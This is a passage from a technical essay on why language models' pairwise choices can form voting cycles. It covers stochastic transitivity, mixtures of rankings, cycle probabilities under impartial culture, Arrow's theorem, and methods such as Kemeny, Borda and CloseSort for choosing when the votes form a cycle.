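Here T is the set of triples. Probabilities of 0.9, 0.9 and 0.6 give a deficit of 0.3, and probabilities of 0.7, 0.6 and 0.78 give none.

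Sampling noise creates some deficit even when the strong condition holds. To find out how much, the paper fitted a curve in which the chance that one item beats another depends only on the gap between their average win rates and never falls as that gap widens. It then simulated 1,000 datasets from the curve. The real deficit was larger than the simulated ones in nearly every case. When the paper repeated the test within each of the eight combinations of wording and order, the real deficit was still significantly larger every time. The typical excess ranged from 0.02 percentage points, for Qwen 3.6 35B on cities, to 9.2 points, for OLMo 3 7B on the runaway car. The curve uses win rates in place of scores, an approximation that works best when the scores are close together, so the smallest excesses may not mean much.

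This rejects any model with one score per item and identically distributed errors. It does not reject the Thurstone model in *Utility Engineering*, by Mazeika and colleagues, which gives each statement its own variance and so can violate the strong condition while keeping a single ranking. Chawla and colleagues nevertheless say that no single ordering can explain the choices, and they name *Utility Engineering* among the studies that assume one.

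Majority voting needs only the weak condition, but Chawla and colleagues give little evidence on how often it fails. They describe one clear cycle, in which GPT-OSS 20B chose to sacrifice a male athlete over a male executive, the executive over an old woman, and the old woman over the athlete. They say in an appendix that they report excess violations of the weak condition, but the table there covers only the strong condition and a still stricter rule that holds in the Bradley-Terry model, so the number of majority cycles is unknown. Their figures for the strong condition also disagree. For DeepSeek-R1 14B on cities, they report that 5.7% of triples violate it in the main text and 42% in another appendix.

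### Several rankings in one model

Chawla and colleagues suspect that one model can hold several consistent orderings because it trains on text by millions of people with incompatible values, and then on feedback from many raters. In their mixture model, a share $\pi_k$ of samples follows ordering k, which has its own score $s_{ik}$ for each item. Within that ordering, a share $\alpha_k$ of choices are coin flips and the rest follow the Bradley-Terry model:

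$$p(i,j) = \sum_k \pi_k\left[\frac{\alpha_k}{2} + \frac{1-\alpha_k}{1+e^{-(s_{ik}-s_{jk})}}\right]$$

They allowed up to five orderings and reported an *effective component count*, $\exp(-\sum_k \pi_k \ln \pi_k)$, where $\pi_k$ is the share of ordering $k$. The count is 2 for two orderings with equal shares and about 1.4 for a 90 to 10 split.

| Model | Runaway car | Jokes | City populations | Half-lives |
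|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-R1 14B | 4.89 | 1.64* | 2.99 | 4.08 |
| GPT-OSS 20B | 3.86 | 2.00 | 2.18 | 1.99 |
| Gemma 3 12B | 1.93 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| Gemma 4 31B | 1.00 | 3.12 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| OLMo 3 7B | 2.43 | 3.49* | 4.86 | 1.00 |
| Qwen 2.5 14B | 2.81* | 1.88 | 3.03 | 4.48 |
| Qwen 3.6 35B | 2.85 | 1.00 | 1.11 | 2.97* |

An asterisk marks a fit that did not converge well. On simulated data, the method recovered up to four orderings reliably but did worse with five, so the counts near 5 are the least certain.

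On questions of value, Chawla and colleagues interpret the orderings as different moral outlooks. Human answers to the runaway-car task had a count of 2.57. About 59% followed an ordering that protects children and pregnant women, 26% followed one that protects doctors, executives and people who obey the law, and 15% followed a third. Gemma 4 31B had a single ordering, which resembled the most common human one (rank correlation 0.68). Gemma 3 12B had two orderings, and neither matched either of the main human outlooks.

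On the factual tasks, different orderings mean that some samples are wrong, and the errors often involved particular items. DeepSeek-R1 14B ranked Denver, the 19th largest US city, third in two orderings that together made up 41% of samples. In its most common ordering, Denver was 41st.

This kind of confusion doesn't always produce a cycle. Suppose 41% of samples put Denver third, the other 59% put it 41st, and all agree on the order of the remaining cities. Any city between those positions then beats Denver 59% of the time. If B and C are two such cities, with B larger, p(B,C) is 1 while p(C,Denver) and p(B,Denver) are both 0.59. This violates the strong condition, but the majority votes still give a consistent ranking, which wrongly puts Denver 41st.

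Chawla and colleagues also tested whether the mixture predicts new choices. They hid all the answers for a fifth of the pairs, fitted the mixture to the rest and repeated this for each fifth. In most cases the mixture did as well as or better than a single Bradley-Terry ordering, with or without coin flips. It helped most on half-lives and the runaway car. It helped little or not at all on cities and jokes, which they attribute to those tasks having close to one ordering. But in their table OLMo 3 7B has counts of 4.86 on cities and 3.49 on jokes, so a high count does not always mean clearly better prediction.

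The mixture also leaves many of the violations unexplained. In eight of the 28 combinations of model and task, the count is 1.00, and a single ordering of this type always meets the strong condition, yet the test found significant violations in all eight. The reported excess deficits average 3.3 percentage points in these cases and 4.1 points in the others, so something other than a mixture of orderings must produce much of the deficit.

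### What else could explain the violations?

Unequal noise is one possible explanation. Denver's position varies widely between samples while most cities' positions change little, as if one item had a large variance. A Thurstone model with a separate variance for each item might predict the hidden pairs as well as the mixture does, but Chawla and colleagues compared the mixture only with Bradley-Terry models. They also acknowledge that they cannot distinguish several orderings from correlated errors between items.

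The prompts could also be responsible, despite the controls for wording and order. The options were labeled with random letters, but the published procedure draws two letters once for each pair and keeps them for every wording and both orders. If a model favors some letters, each pair's result shifts according to its letters, and repeating the test within one wording and order does not remove the shift. The researchers did not check separately for label effects. Mazeika and colleagues found a lean toward "A" or "B" on close pairs, so this is a realistic concern. Drawing new letters for every sample would address it.

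A model may also weigh several attributes, with the deciding one depending on the pair. Suppose it spares the younger person when two people's ages differ by more than 30 years, and otherwise spares the one with the more prestigious job. Given an unemployed 30-year-old, a 50-year-old teacher and a 70-year-old doctor, it spares the teacher over the unemployed person, the doctor over the teacher, and the unemployed person over the doctor. These choices form a cycle and are the same in every sample, so they can't come from a mixture of consistent rankings.

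The triangle inequality can distinguish this case from a mixture. Any mixture of the kind Chawla and colleagues fit must satisfy it, because Bradley-Terry choices and coin flips are mixtures of rankings. The attribute-switching model violates it, since 1 + 1 − 0 = 2, which is above the limit of 1. Chawla and colleagues do not report this test. Song and colleagues rejected the mixture in ten of 300 cases, which shows that such violations can occur, though rarely in their gambles. Mixtures had less support in a 2026 test on moral values, which a later section covers.

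If the samples follow different value orderings, a developer can state in the prompt which values should count. If the model changes its criterion from pair to pair, the developer also has to specify how to weigh the criteria against each other.

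## How likely are voting cycles when samples follow different rankings?

If one model's samples follow several rankings, as the mixtures that Chawla and colleagues fitted suggest, the votes can form a cycle even if every sample is consistent. Since the 1950s, voting theorists have calculated how often this happens when voters rank the options at random. Their best-known figure, about 9% for three options and many voters, is a useful benchmark but a poor forecast for a single model's samples. For one model, the chance of a cycle depends on which rankings it gives, and usually moves toward zero or one with more samples.

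### Voters who rank at random

The standard assumption, called *impartial culture*, is that each voter independently picks a ranking uniformly at random. Mossel (2020), in *Probabilistic Aspects of Voting, Intransitivity and Manipulation*, derives the chance of a cycle among three options and traces the result to Guilbaud in 1952.

Each ranking can be written as three signs, x, y and z. x is +1 if A is above B, y is +1 if B is above C, and z is +1 if C is above A, and each is −1 otherwise. Of the eight patterns of signs, +++ and −−− are cycles, so no ranking produces them. In the other six, x and y have the same sign twice and opposite signs four times, so the average of xy is 2/6 − 4/6 = −1/3. The same holds for the other two pairs.

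Now let X, Y and Z be the signs of the three majority votes among an odd number of voters. The votes form a cycle exactly when X = Y = Z. The expression (1 + XY + YZ + ZX)/4 equals 1 in that case and 0 otherwise, so the chance of a cycle is (1 + 3E[XY])/4, where E[XY] is the average of XY. With many voters, the winning margins on two pairs behave like normal variables with correlation r = −1/3. Two such variables have the same sign with probability 1 − arccos(r)/π, which gives

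$$P(\text{cycle}) = 1 - \frac{3\arccos(r)}{2\pi}$$

For r = −1/3, the probability of a cycle approaches 8.77% as the number of voters grows. With three voters it is 5.6%, because 12 of the 216 possible combinations of rankings form a cycle. It rises to 6.9% with five voters and 8.2% with 15.

The same formula applies when a fresh batch of samples votes on each pair. If the model is indifferent among the options, the three votes are independent, so r = 0 and the chance of a cycle is 25%. Cycles are less common when each sample gives a complete ranking, because a ranking that puts A above B is more likely than not to put A above C as well. *An Analysis of Random Elections with Large Numbers of Voters* (Harrison-Trainor, 2020) shows more generally that the more cyclic a set of winning margins is, the less likely random rankings are to produce it.

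### More options

With four or more options, the votes can contain a cycle and still have a clear winner if the cycle is among the losing options. The table separates the two cases for a large number of voters. The first two columns of percentages come from Harrison-Trainor, and the last assumes that an indifferent model answers each pair separately.

| Options | Rankings: no option beats all others | Rankings: a cycle somewhere | Separate pairs: a cycle somewhere |
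|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 9% | 9% | 25% |
| 4 | 18% | 26% | 63% |
| 5 | 25% | 47% | 88% |

With ten options, random rankings leave no overall winner 49% of the time. The first column matters most for a system that needs only the best option, because it can ignore cycles among lower-ranked options. A system that must output a complete ranking has to handle every cycle.

Many systems have few samples and many options. For three voters and n options, the chance that some option beats all the others is roughly 2.78/√n when n is large, or about 9% with 1,000 options. May first proved this result, which Sauermann (2022) gives in *On the probability of a Condorcet winner*. Sauermann's own theorem covers any fixed odd number of voters, 2k−1, and shows that the chance falls in proportion to $n^{-(k-1)/k}$, so it falls faster with n when there are more voters.

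*Statistical Impossibility and Possibility of Aligning LLMs with Human Preferences* (2025) proves that the chance of a cycle approaches 100% exponentially fast as the number of options grows. This is because the options can be divided into separate groups of three, and under random rankings each group has an independent chance of containing a cycle. With three samples, that chance is 1/18 per group. A list of 100 options contains 33 such groups, so the chance of at least one cycle is at least 1 − (17/18)^33, or about 85%.

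The theorem also covers the Luce model, in which each option $i$ has a weight $w_i$ and each voter builds a ranking from the top by drawing options in proportion to their weights. This case is relevant to systems that rank long lists, since real samples do favour some options over others. However, the theorem fixes the number of voters and adds options, and its constants can depend on the number of voters. In a Luce ranking, A is above B with probability $w_A/(w_A+w_B)$, the Bradley-Terry formula, so enough samples will recover the ranking by weight for a fixed list of options with different weights.

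A clear winner is least likely under a distribution that uses only n rankings of the n options, each of which starts at a different point in one fixed order and wraps around at the end. For three options, these are Condorcet's A B C, B C A and C A B. Gehrlein had argued that random rankings were the worst case, which Sauermann disproves. With three voters and eight options, a clear winner exists 34% of the time under the worst distribution, compared with 73% under random rankings. A ranking sampled from the worst distribution places each option above the next with probability (n−1)/n, so a cycle through ten options can consist entirely of 90% majorities.

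### One prompt, one distribution

Random rankings are a poor model of samples from one system because they require every choice probability to be exactly one half. Winning margins then come only from chance, and Harrison-Trainor notes that they are typically on the order of √N for N voters. If a model picks A over B even 51% of the time, the expected margin is 0.02N, which exceeds typical chance margins once N is large enough.

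Xia (2020), in *The Smoothed Possibility of Social Choice*, turns this into a general theorem. Xia notes that critics have long called random rankings unrealistic, but that no alternative model is widely accepted. The theorem therefore covers any set of allowed distributions over rankings, as long as each distribution gives every ranking at least some minimum probability. An adversary assigns one of these distributions to each voter, and the voters draw their rankings independently. For a fixed number of options, the highest chance of a cycle the adversary can achieve either shrinks exponentially as voters are added or doesn't vanish. It shrinks exponentially if no mixture of the allowed distributions has a cycle in its majority relation, where a tie can count in either direction.

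For repeated samples of one prompt, the set contains a single distribution, so the adversary has nothing to choose. If no pair is tied, the chance of a cycle goes to zero or 100% as the number of samples grows, depending on whether the choice probabilities fit a ranking, just as it does for repeated comparisons. If a tie could complete a cycle, the chance can approach a value in between. For example, if 50% of samples rank the options A B C, 25% rank them B C A and 25% rank them C A B, then A beats B and B beats C by three to one, but A and C tie. A large odd number of samples therefore produces a cycle about half the time.

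The classical 8.77% also depends on ties, since random rankings tie every pair.

If a model ranks three options A B C 40% of the time, B C A 35% and C A B 25%, then adding the shares of the rankings that place the first option of each pair above the second gives p(A,B) = 0.65, p(B,C) = 0.75 and p(C,A) = 0.60. These majority preferences form a cycle. The table shows how often the cycle appears in the votes.

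| Samples | Cycle if each sample gives a whole ranking | Cycle if each pair gets its own samples |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0% | 33% |
| 3 | 21% | 41% |
| 15 | 66% | 69% |
| 101 | 98% | 98% |

The sample counts in the right-hand column are per pair, so that method uses three times as many calls. Asking for whole rankings helps when there are few samples, because a single ranking can't contain a cycle. The advantage is gone by 101 samples, since both methods converge on the same three probabilities. A developer who tests a system with one ranking per prompt would see no cycles and might then introduce them by adding votes.

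As the number of samples grows, the probability of a cycle on a single prompt nearly always approaches zero or one, so the more useful measure is the share of prompts with a cyclic distribution. Theory provides only benchmarks for this share. If every way of dividing the samples among the six rankings of three options is equally likely, one prompt in 16 has a cycle. Real models' samples don't follow this assumption, so the actual rate has to be measured in experiments.

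Xia's condition on mixtures matters when a system pools several models. Suppose each of three models gives a different one of Condorcet's rankings 80% of the time and each of the other two 10% of the time. With enough samples from any one model, majority voting gives that model's most frequent ranking. Pooling equal numbers of samples from all three gives a cycle in which each pairwise majority is two to one. The cycle persists until one model supplies more than 57% of the samples.

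### Cycles from two orderings

Two fixed rankings of unequal weight can't produce a cycle, because the majority agrees with the heavier ranking on every pair. If the weights are equal, the options tie wherever the two rankings differ, and a tie-breaking rule decides.

The result changes if each ordering is noisy, as in the mixtures from the previous section. Suppose 40% of samples follow the ordering A B C, with Bradley-Terry score gaps of 5 between neighbours, and the other 60% follow C B A, with gaps of 1.2.

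| | First ordering (40%) | Second ordering (60%) | All samples |
|---|---|---|---|
| p(A,B) | 0.99 | 0.23 | 0.54 |
| p(B,C) | 0.99 | 0.23 | 0.54 |
| p(C,A) | 0.00 | 0.92 | 0.55 |

The minority's samples are nearly unanimous on every pair. On neighbouring items, about a quarter of the majority's samples agree with the minority, which is enough for the minority's preference to win both votes. The score gap between A and C is twice as large, so few of the majority's samples deviate and its preference wins. Each ordering satisfies strong stochastic transitivity by itself, but the mixture fails even weak stochastic transitivity.

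The cycle is hard to see in small tests because all three votes are close. It appears in the votes only about half the time with 101 samples per pair, and about 98% of the time with 1,001. So a fitted mixture of two orderings doesn't rule out a cycle. To check for one, a developer has to combine the mixture weights with the noise in each ordering and look at the resulting choice probabilities.

### Disagreements that cannot form a cycle

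Some kinds of disagreement never lead to cycles, however the samples divide. The best known is *single-peakedness*, which Duncan Black identified in 1948. *Preference Restrictions in Computational Social Choice* (Elkind, Lackner and Peters, 2022) gives the example of housemates choosing a thermostat setting. The options lie along a line, and each voter has a favourite point and likes an option less the further it lies from that point in either direction. Someone whose favourite is 20 degrees might put 18 or 22 next, but wouldn't put 26 above 22. When a system asks for a price, a budget or a severity rating, the samples may be single-peaked.

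These preferences can't form a cycle because, if B lies between A and C on the line, no voter ranks B last of the three. Suppose A beats B, B beats C and C beats A. More than half of the voters put A above B and more than half put C above A, so at least one voter does both and has the ranking C, A, B, which puts B last. A cycle in the other direction would need a voter with the ranking A, C, B, which also puts B last.

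With an odd number of voters, the winner is the favourite of the *median voter*, the one in the middle when voters are sorted by favourite. More than half the voters have their favourite at or to the left of the median voter's, and they prefer the median voter's favourite to anything further right. The same reasoning covers options to the left. The full majority ranking is also consistent, but it may not match any voter's ranking. For example, if three samples on the line A, B, C, D give the rankings A B C D, B C D A and C B A D, the majority ranking is B C A D, which none of them gave.

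A related condition orders the voters, rather than the options, along a line. Suppose samples give suppliers the same ratings for price and reliability and differ only in the weight w they give price. The gap between two suppliers' weighted scores is linear in w, so it changes sign at most once. If we sort the samples by w, those that prefer A to B are all at one end. Any majority must therefore include the median sample, so the majority relation is that sample's ranking. Elkind and colleagues call such preferences *single-crossing*.

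This protection disappears with a third criterion. If the options rank A B C on price, B C A on reliability and C A B on speed, then three samples that each rank by a different criterion reproduce Condorcet's example. Elkind and colleagues prove that any collection of rankings of up to four options is single-peaked on some pair of axes, so requiring rankings to be single-peaked in two dimensions doesn't rule out cycles for short lists either.

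The most general condition of this type is Amartya Sen's *value restriction*. It requires that every set of three options include one that no voter ranks first, one that no voter ranks in the middle, or one that no voter ranks last of the three. Single-peaked preferences satisfy it because the option between the other two on the shared scale is never ranked last. Preferences that compare categories before members also satisfy it. For example, if every sample ranks both European cities above the American one or both below it, the American city is never in the middle.

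Value restriction is equivalent to the absence of a Condorcet triple, meaning three samples that rank some three options as A B C, B C A and C A B. With an odd number of samples, a set without such a triple has no majority cycle, because in a cycle every two majorities would share a sample, and the three shared samples would form a triple. A set with a triple can still have no cycle. If three of five samples rank the options C A B and the other two rank them A B C and B C A, the majority ranking is C A B.

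A developer can check the condition by asking for complete rankings and recording, for every set of three options, which of the six possible orders occur. Ten options have 120 such sets. A set fails if all of A B C, B C A and C A B occur, or all three of the reverse orders. Looking for a cycle directly in the votes is easier, but the result applies only to that tally. If the samples pass the stricter check, a later batch with the same rankings in different proportions cannot produce a cycle either.

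The check can pass on one batch of samples and fail on a later one, because an order absent from 100 samples could still make up as much as 3% of the model's output. A noisy model will eventually give every order, so with enough samples almost any set of options fails. The condition is also harder to meet with longer lists. With five options, at most 20 of the 120 possible rankings can occur together without breaking it, and with six options, at most 45 of 720.

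A few exceptions do little harm, however. Suppose 4% of samples put the middle option B last. In a cycle where A beats B and C beats A, the samples in both majorities rank C first, A second and B last, so they make up at most 4%. The two majorities add up to at most 104%, so the smaller is at most 52%. If samples are nearly single-peaked, any cycle therefore includes at least one very close vote, which a system could treat as a tie.

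### When samples think alike

Samples from one model, or from models with similar training data, tend to favor the same answers. This weakens a jury, because votes that share mistakes count as fewer independent votes. When the samples are rankings, this similarity also makes cycles less common. In the extreme case, which Sauermann describes, every voter draws the same ranking and a clear winner always exists.

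A much weaker resemblance between samples can be enough to make cycles unlikely. If 20% of samples follow one common ranking and the rest rank three options at random, every pair splits 60 to 40 in favour of the common ranking. With 101 samples for each pair, the chance of a cycle falls from 25% to about 2%. The share needed depends on how the other samples divide. If they split equally among Condorcet's three rankings, a common group of more than 25% removes the cycle, whichever ranking it follows. If the common ranking is A B C and the others split equally between B C A and C A B, the group must be more than half of the samples. A majority is always enough, because its ranking wins every vote.

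The common ranking can be wrong. If a question has a correct ranking but samples favor the wrong order 60 to 40 on all three pairs, majority votes with 101 samples per pair get all three wrong about 94% of the time. Cycles are just as rare as they would be if samples favored the correct order by the same margin.

This also complicates the usual advice to mix models. Combining models that make different mistakes improves votes on factual questions, but on questions of value, pooling models that favour different rankings can produce cycles. Xia's theorem allows any correlation between the voters' underlying preferences, and its result depends on the range of distributions those preferences might have. If every model in a pool leans the same way on each pair of options, and those leans form a ranking, no mixture of the models has a cycle. If some models lean differently, whether there is a cycle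 can depend on each model's share of the pool.

Kohli measured the correlation among nine judges on questions with human labels, so the result doesn't show that models' rankings of values are equally alike. The closest evidence comes from Mazeika and colleagues, who found a cycle rate below 1% for their largest models. That is far below the 9% for random rankings, as one would expect if most of a model's samples share an ordering. But each test used a single model, and the pooled votes of several such models could still form cycles if the models' orderings differ.

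## How can a system choose when its votes form a cycle?

In the previous section, a mixture of three rankings gave p(A,B) = 0.65, p(B,C) = 0.75 and p(C,A) = 0.60. With many samples, majority voting ranks A above B, B above C and C above A. If A, B and C are suppliers and a system has to order from one of them, any choice loses a majority vote to another supplier. Several standard rules always return an answer, but they don't all return the same one.

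### Five rules on one cycle

| Rule | What it uses | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Borda | Average win rate: A 0.525, B 0.55, C 0.425 | B, A, C |
| Bradley-Terry | One fitted score per option | B, A, C |
| Kemeny | Total support for each complete order | A, B, C |
| Copeland | Number of pairs each option wins | Three-way tie |
| Knockout | Two options meet, and the winner meets the third | The option that skips the first match |

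Borda's rule puts B first because B wins by a large margin against C and loses by a smaller one to A. The Bradley-Terry model gives the same order, as it always does when every pair has the same number of samples. Its fitted probabilities are 0.48 for A over B, 0.58 for B over C and 0.43 for C over A. Each is 0.17 below the real figure because the fit drops the cyclic part of the preferences, which is equal for all three pairs, and keeps the part that a ranking can explain. The order B, A, C matches only one of the three majorities, B over C. Scores that put A above B above C would match two, but no scores can match all three. *Statistical Impossibility and Possibility of Aligning LLMs with Human Preferences* proves that a single score per answer can match a group's majority preferences if and only if they contain no Condorcet cycle.

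Kemeny's rule adds up the pairwise support for each of the six possible orders and picks the order with the highest total. A B C gets 0.65 + 0.75 + 0.40 = 1.80, B C A gets 1.70, and no other order gets more than 1.50. With three options in a cycle, the rule reverses the weakest majority, here the 60% for C over A. Copeland's rule ties all three because each wins one pair and loses one.

In a knockout, if A and B meet first, A wins and then loses to C. If B and C meet first, B wins and then loses to A. If C and A meet first, C wins and then loses to B. Whoever sets the order of matches therefore picks the winner, and in software that order may just be the order of items in a list.

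The winners under Borda's and Kemeny's rules also depend on sampling luck, because the totals are close. With 101 samples per pair, Borda's rule puts B first in only about two thirds of runs, and Kemeny's rule puts A first in about three quarters.

Now suppose supplier C goes out of business. Only the vote between A and B remains, which A wins with 65%, so Borda's rule switches from B to A. Its rankings never contain a cycle, but its choice depends on which options are available. Kemeny's rule keeps A in this case, but if B drops out instead, it switches from A to C. No rule can avoid this if it follows the majority whenever there are only two options. Whichever of the three it picks, one of the others beats that option, so removing the third makes the rule switch.

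Adding an option can reverse the order of two others even without a cycle. In *Beyond Arrow*, Gordienko, Jansen and colleagues (2026) ranked language models on a benchmark by treating each measure, such as accuracy or speed, as a voter. On a set of world history questions, they ordered 15 models by average rank, which is Borda's rule, and Claude 3 Opus came third and GPT-3.5 fifth. When they added Llama 2, GPT-3.5 moved ahead of Claude. Llama 2 was less accurate than all 15 models, but its speed was between those of GPT-3.5 and Claude, so it lowered Claude's speed rank without changing GPT-3.5's. They found such reversals in 44 of the benchmark's 57 subjects. Majority voting produced at least one cycle in 51 subjects, though they searched over many combinations of measures.

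### Arrow's theorem

In 1950 the economist Kenneth Arrow proved that the trouble goes beyond these five rules. His theorem covers any rule that turns individual rankings into a collective one, with at least three options and at least two voters. No such rule meets all of these conditions, which the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Arrow's Theorem* sets out in much the same way:

- *Unrestricted domain*: the rule works for every possible combination of individual rankings.
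- *Unanimity*: if every voter ranks X above Y, so does the group.
- *Independence of irrelevant alternatives*: the group's comparison of X and Y depends only on how each voter compares X and Y.
- *Non-dictatorship*: no voter's strict preferences always become the group's.
- *Transitivity*: the result is always a consistent ranking, possibly with ties.

A system that votes separately on each pair of options satisfies independence automatically, because only the votes on that pair count. Majority voting also meets every other condition except transitivity. The theorem still applies to other voting rules, such as one with a different threshold for each pair. If the rule follows unanimous votes and has no dictator, some combination of consistent samples will make its choices inconsistent. Livson and Prokopenko prove the stronger result that some combination produces a cycle through all the options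 (possibly including ties), so the system cannot identify a best one.

The theorem doesn't establish how often this happens, and one model's samples may never produce a troublesome combination for the options a system faces. It also doesn't show that all rules are equally good. The *Literature Review Of Multi-Agent Debate For Problem-Solving* (2025) treats each agent's solution to a problem as its preference and infers from Arrow's theorem that no optimal way of deciding exists. That inference fails for problems with a right answer, because we can rank the rules by how often they select it.

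A developer can still decide which condition to give up. Dictatorship is less objectionable for samples than for people. The system could draw one complete ranking and follow it in every decision, which would make its choices consistent and independent of the menu. But it would ignore the other samples, and in the example it would follow C A B, the least common of the three rankings, in a quarter of runs.

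Gordienko and colleagues prefer to give up unrestricted domain, arguing that benchmark measures are systematically related. They tested 3,486 combinations of models and measures. In 1,426 of these, the measures' rankings were single-peaked on all 57 subjects, so majority voting on them could not produce a cycle. A developer who relies on single-peakedness has to check that it holds for the system's own options, and a new option can break it.

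### Repairing the votes

Most practical repairs give up independence instead. They return the ranking that best fits all the votes together, as Kemeny's rule does. Two recent methods apply this idea to comparisons by judge models, but they make different assumptions about what a cycle means.

*Voting with the Graph* (Liu, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) presents a method for training called Topological Consensus Rewards. A judge model compares several answers to the same question in pairs, and the results become rewards for the model that wrote the answers. With four answers per question, between 5.0% (GPT-5.2) and 8.2% (DeepSeek-V3.2) of the sets contained a cycle. The method draws an arrow from the winner to the loser of each pair, with no arrow for ties. It then orders the answers, placing unbeaten ones first and those with no wins last. Among the rest, it repeatedly takes the one with the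 most wins minus losses. Finally, it deletes every arrow that points against the order and scores each answer by its remaining wins minus losses.

In the suppliers' cycle, every option has one win and one loss, so the tie-break determines the order. If it picks A, the method deletes the arrow from C to A, and A, B and C score 1, 0 and −1. If it picks C, the order is C, A, B, which overturns the 75% majority for B over C.

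The method treats cycles as a sign of random mistakes. If a true ranking exists and the judge wrongly puts the worst answer above the best, each answer in between forms a cycle with those two, provided the judge ranks it correctly against both. A correct arrow appears in a cycle only if the judge makes a mistake elsewhere, so the arrows in the most cycles are the most likely to be wrong. In simulations with 8 to 12 answers, where each judgment was right 70% to 90% of the time, 85% of the arrows the method deleted were mistakes, compared with 20% of all arrows. But the simulations assume a true ranking and random errors, so they only show that the method works when those assumptions hold.

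With only four answers, cycles are also a poor way to find mistakes. Three of the six pairs are neighbours in the true ranking, and a single mistake between neighbours swaps them without creating a cycle. A single mistake between answers two places apart creates a cycle of three, but each answer in the cycle beats one of the other two and loses to the other, so the arrows don't show which judgment is wrong.

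The paper's figures suggest that most mistakes leave no cycle. With one prompt, the judge was right 85.7% of the time and 6.7% of the sets contained a cycle. If its mistakes were independent and equally likely on every pair, more than a quarter of the sets would have contained one. Many of the mistakes must therefore be consistent with one another or occur between answers of similar quality, and deleting cycles can't remove such mistakes.

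The gains in training were small. A model trained on the repaired rewards scored 52.9 on Arena-Hard, a benchmark of difficult user requests, compared with 51.6 when trained on plain win rates and 52.5 with HodgeRank, an older method that fits scores by least squares. Each figure is an average of five runs, with standard deviations of about one point. Removing arrows from cycles at random gave 51.6, no better than leaving the cycles alone.

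### Weighing the majorities

Topological Consensus Rewards uses only the winner of each pair, so a 51% majority counts as much as a 99% one. *Close and Sort* (Liu, Chen and Yan, 2026) instead weights each pair by its log-odds, ln[p/(1−p)], and looks for the order whose pairs have the highest product of probabilities. For the suppliers, the order A B C scores 0.65 × 0.75 × 0.40 = 0.195, and the runner-up, B C A, scores 0.158.

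The weights can change the answer completely. In one of their examples, with its log-odds divided by ten to give realistic probabilities, the majorities are:

| Pair | Majority |
|---|---|
| C over A | 92% |
| A over B | 82% |
| A over D | 69% |
| D over C | 65% |
| B over C | 62% |
| B over D | 55% |

A rule that overturns as few majorities as possible returns A B D C, which overturns only the 92% majority for C over A. A rule that gives larger majorities more weight returns C A B D, which overturns the 65% and 62% majorities instead. In random examples of the kind studied, the unweighted rule missed the best weighted order 14.7% of the time with four options and 63.6% with 32 options.

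Finding the best order is hard in general because the number of possible orders grows so quickly. Liu, Chen and Yan show that it becomes easy if each option i can have a pair of coordinates $(x_i, y_i)$ such that

$$\ln\frac{p(i,j)}{p(j,i)} = x_i y_j - y_i x_j$$

CloseSort treats each pair of coordinates as an arrow from the origin. It adds a closing arrow that cancels the sum of the others, sorts all the arrows by angle and lists the options counterclockwise from the closing arrow. For the suppliers, A can point to 90 degrees, B to 180 and C to 283. The closing arrow then points to 75, so the order is A, B, C. A cycle has no natural beginning because its options go round a circle, and the closing arrow marks where cutting that circle contradicts the votes least.

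Coordinates that fit exactly always exist for three options but usually not for more, in which case the method uses the closest fit. Liu, Chen and Yan tested it on 3,600 groups of seven similarly good language models, each compared on five questions by one of ten judges. The votes contained a cycle in 34.7% of the groups. In those groups, CloseSort's order fell short of the best possible weighted order by 5.5% of the total weight, compared with 9.9% for Borda's rule. But a computer can find the best order of seven options in a fraction of a second, and their exact search took 0.44 seconds for 18. CloseSort is therefore useful mainly for longer lists or for systems that rank very often. It also needs a result for every pair, which requires many more comparisons as the list grows.

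These cycles also differ from the kind that Topological Consensus Rewards assumes. The judge scored each model's answer to each question, and the higher score won the pair. On any one question, the scores put the seven models in a consistent order, with possible ties, so a cycle could arise only from combining votes across questions, as in Condorcet's example. Different models may be better at different questions, and with five questions the mix varies a lot from group to group.

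### What a repair does to a real disagreement

If a cycle comes from random mistakes around a true ranking, deleting it is a way to recover that ranking. Drawing more samples would also remove the cycle, so a developer can test for this kind of cycle by doing so. The suppliers' cycle appears more often as the system draws more samples, so it is not this kind. Topological Consensus Rewards uses one verdict per pair, so it cannot distinguish the two kinds.

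When the cycle comes from samples with different rankings, there is no single underlying ranking for a repair to recover, and the repair may produce an order that none of the samples gave. In the suppliers' mixture, the samples gave only A B C, B C A and C A B, but Borda's rule returned B A C.

Deleting one arrow from a cycle of three always leaves an order that at least one sample gave. Suppose it leaves A B C. If no sample ranked the options that way, no sample could favour both A over B and B over C, so the two majorities could not both exceed one half. The same reasoning covers the other two orders that a deletion can leave. In the suppliers' case, Kemeny's order is the one given by the largest group of samples, 40%.

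With four options, deleting an arrow from a cycle can leave an order that no sample gave. Suppose three samples rank the options A D B C, B D C A and C D A B. D beats each of the others by two to one, and A, B and C form a cycle. Deleting an arrow from the cycle leaves D A B C, D B C A or D C A B, but every sample put D second. Putting D first is still a sensible compromise, but the order of the other three is arbitrary, since each of these orders contradicts one two-to-one majority and the samples give no reason to prefer one.

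In training, that arbitrary order becomes a reward. Answers that are better in different ways, such as accuracy or originality, would get different scores because of a tie-break, and the log would look the same as if the judge had a clear preference. Liu, Zhang and colleagues acknowledge that their method may discard valid preferences in such cases. They suggest checking whether the same cyclic pattern recurs across questions, because random mistakes would rarely repeat it.

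### Leaving some pairs undecided

A system can also decline to rank some pairs. The strictest version prefers X to Y only if every sample does. If each sample has a consistent ranking, this can't produce a cycle, because samples that all rank X above Y and Y above Z must all rank X above Z. In the suppliers' mixture, the samples don't all agree on any pair, so the system keeps whichever supplier it already has and turns down the first offer in the money pump from the first section.

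John Wentworth's essay *Why Subagents?* (2019) describes a committee that chooses pizza and must agree unanimously to any change. One member wants pepperoni and the other wants mushrooms. The committee will trade a plain pizza for either, but it will never swap pepperoni for mushroom or mushroom for pepperoni, whereas an indifferent chooser would accept both swaps. Wentworth argues that any preferences over a finite set of options, even incomplete preferences, match those of some committee with this rule if they contain no cycles. The weakness of these committees is that their choice depends on where they start. A committee with no pizza at all needs some other way to choose between pepperoni and mushroom.

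Supermajorities leave fewer pairs undecided. As with linked questions, a threshold above (k−1)/k rules out a cycle through k options, because a consistent ranking must disagree with at least one of the cycle's k preferences. With three options, any threshold above two thirds is enough to prevent cycles.

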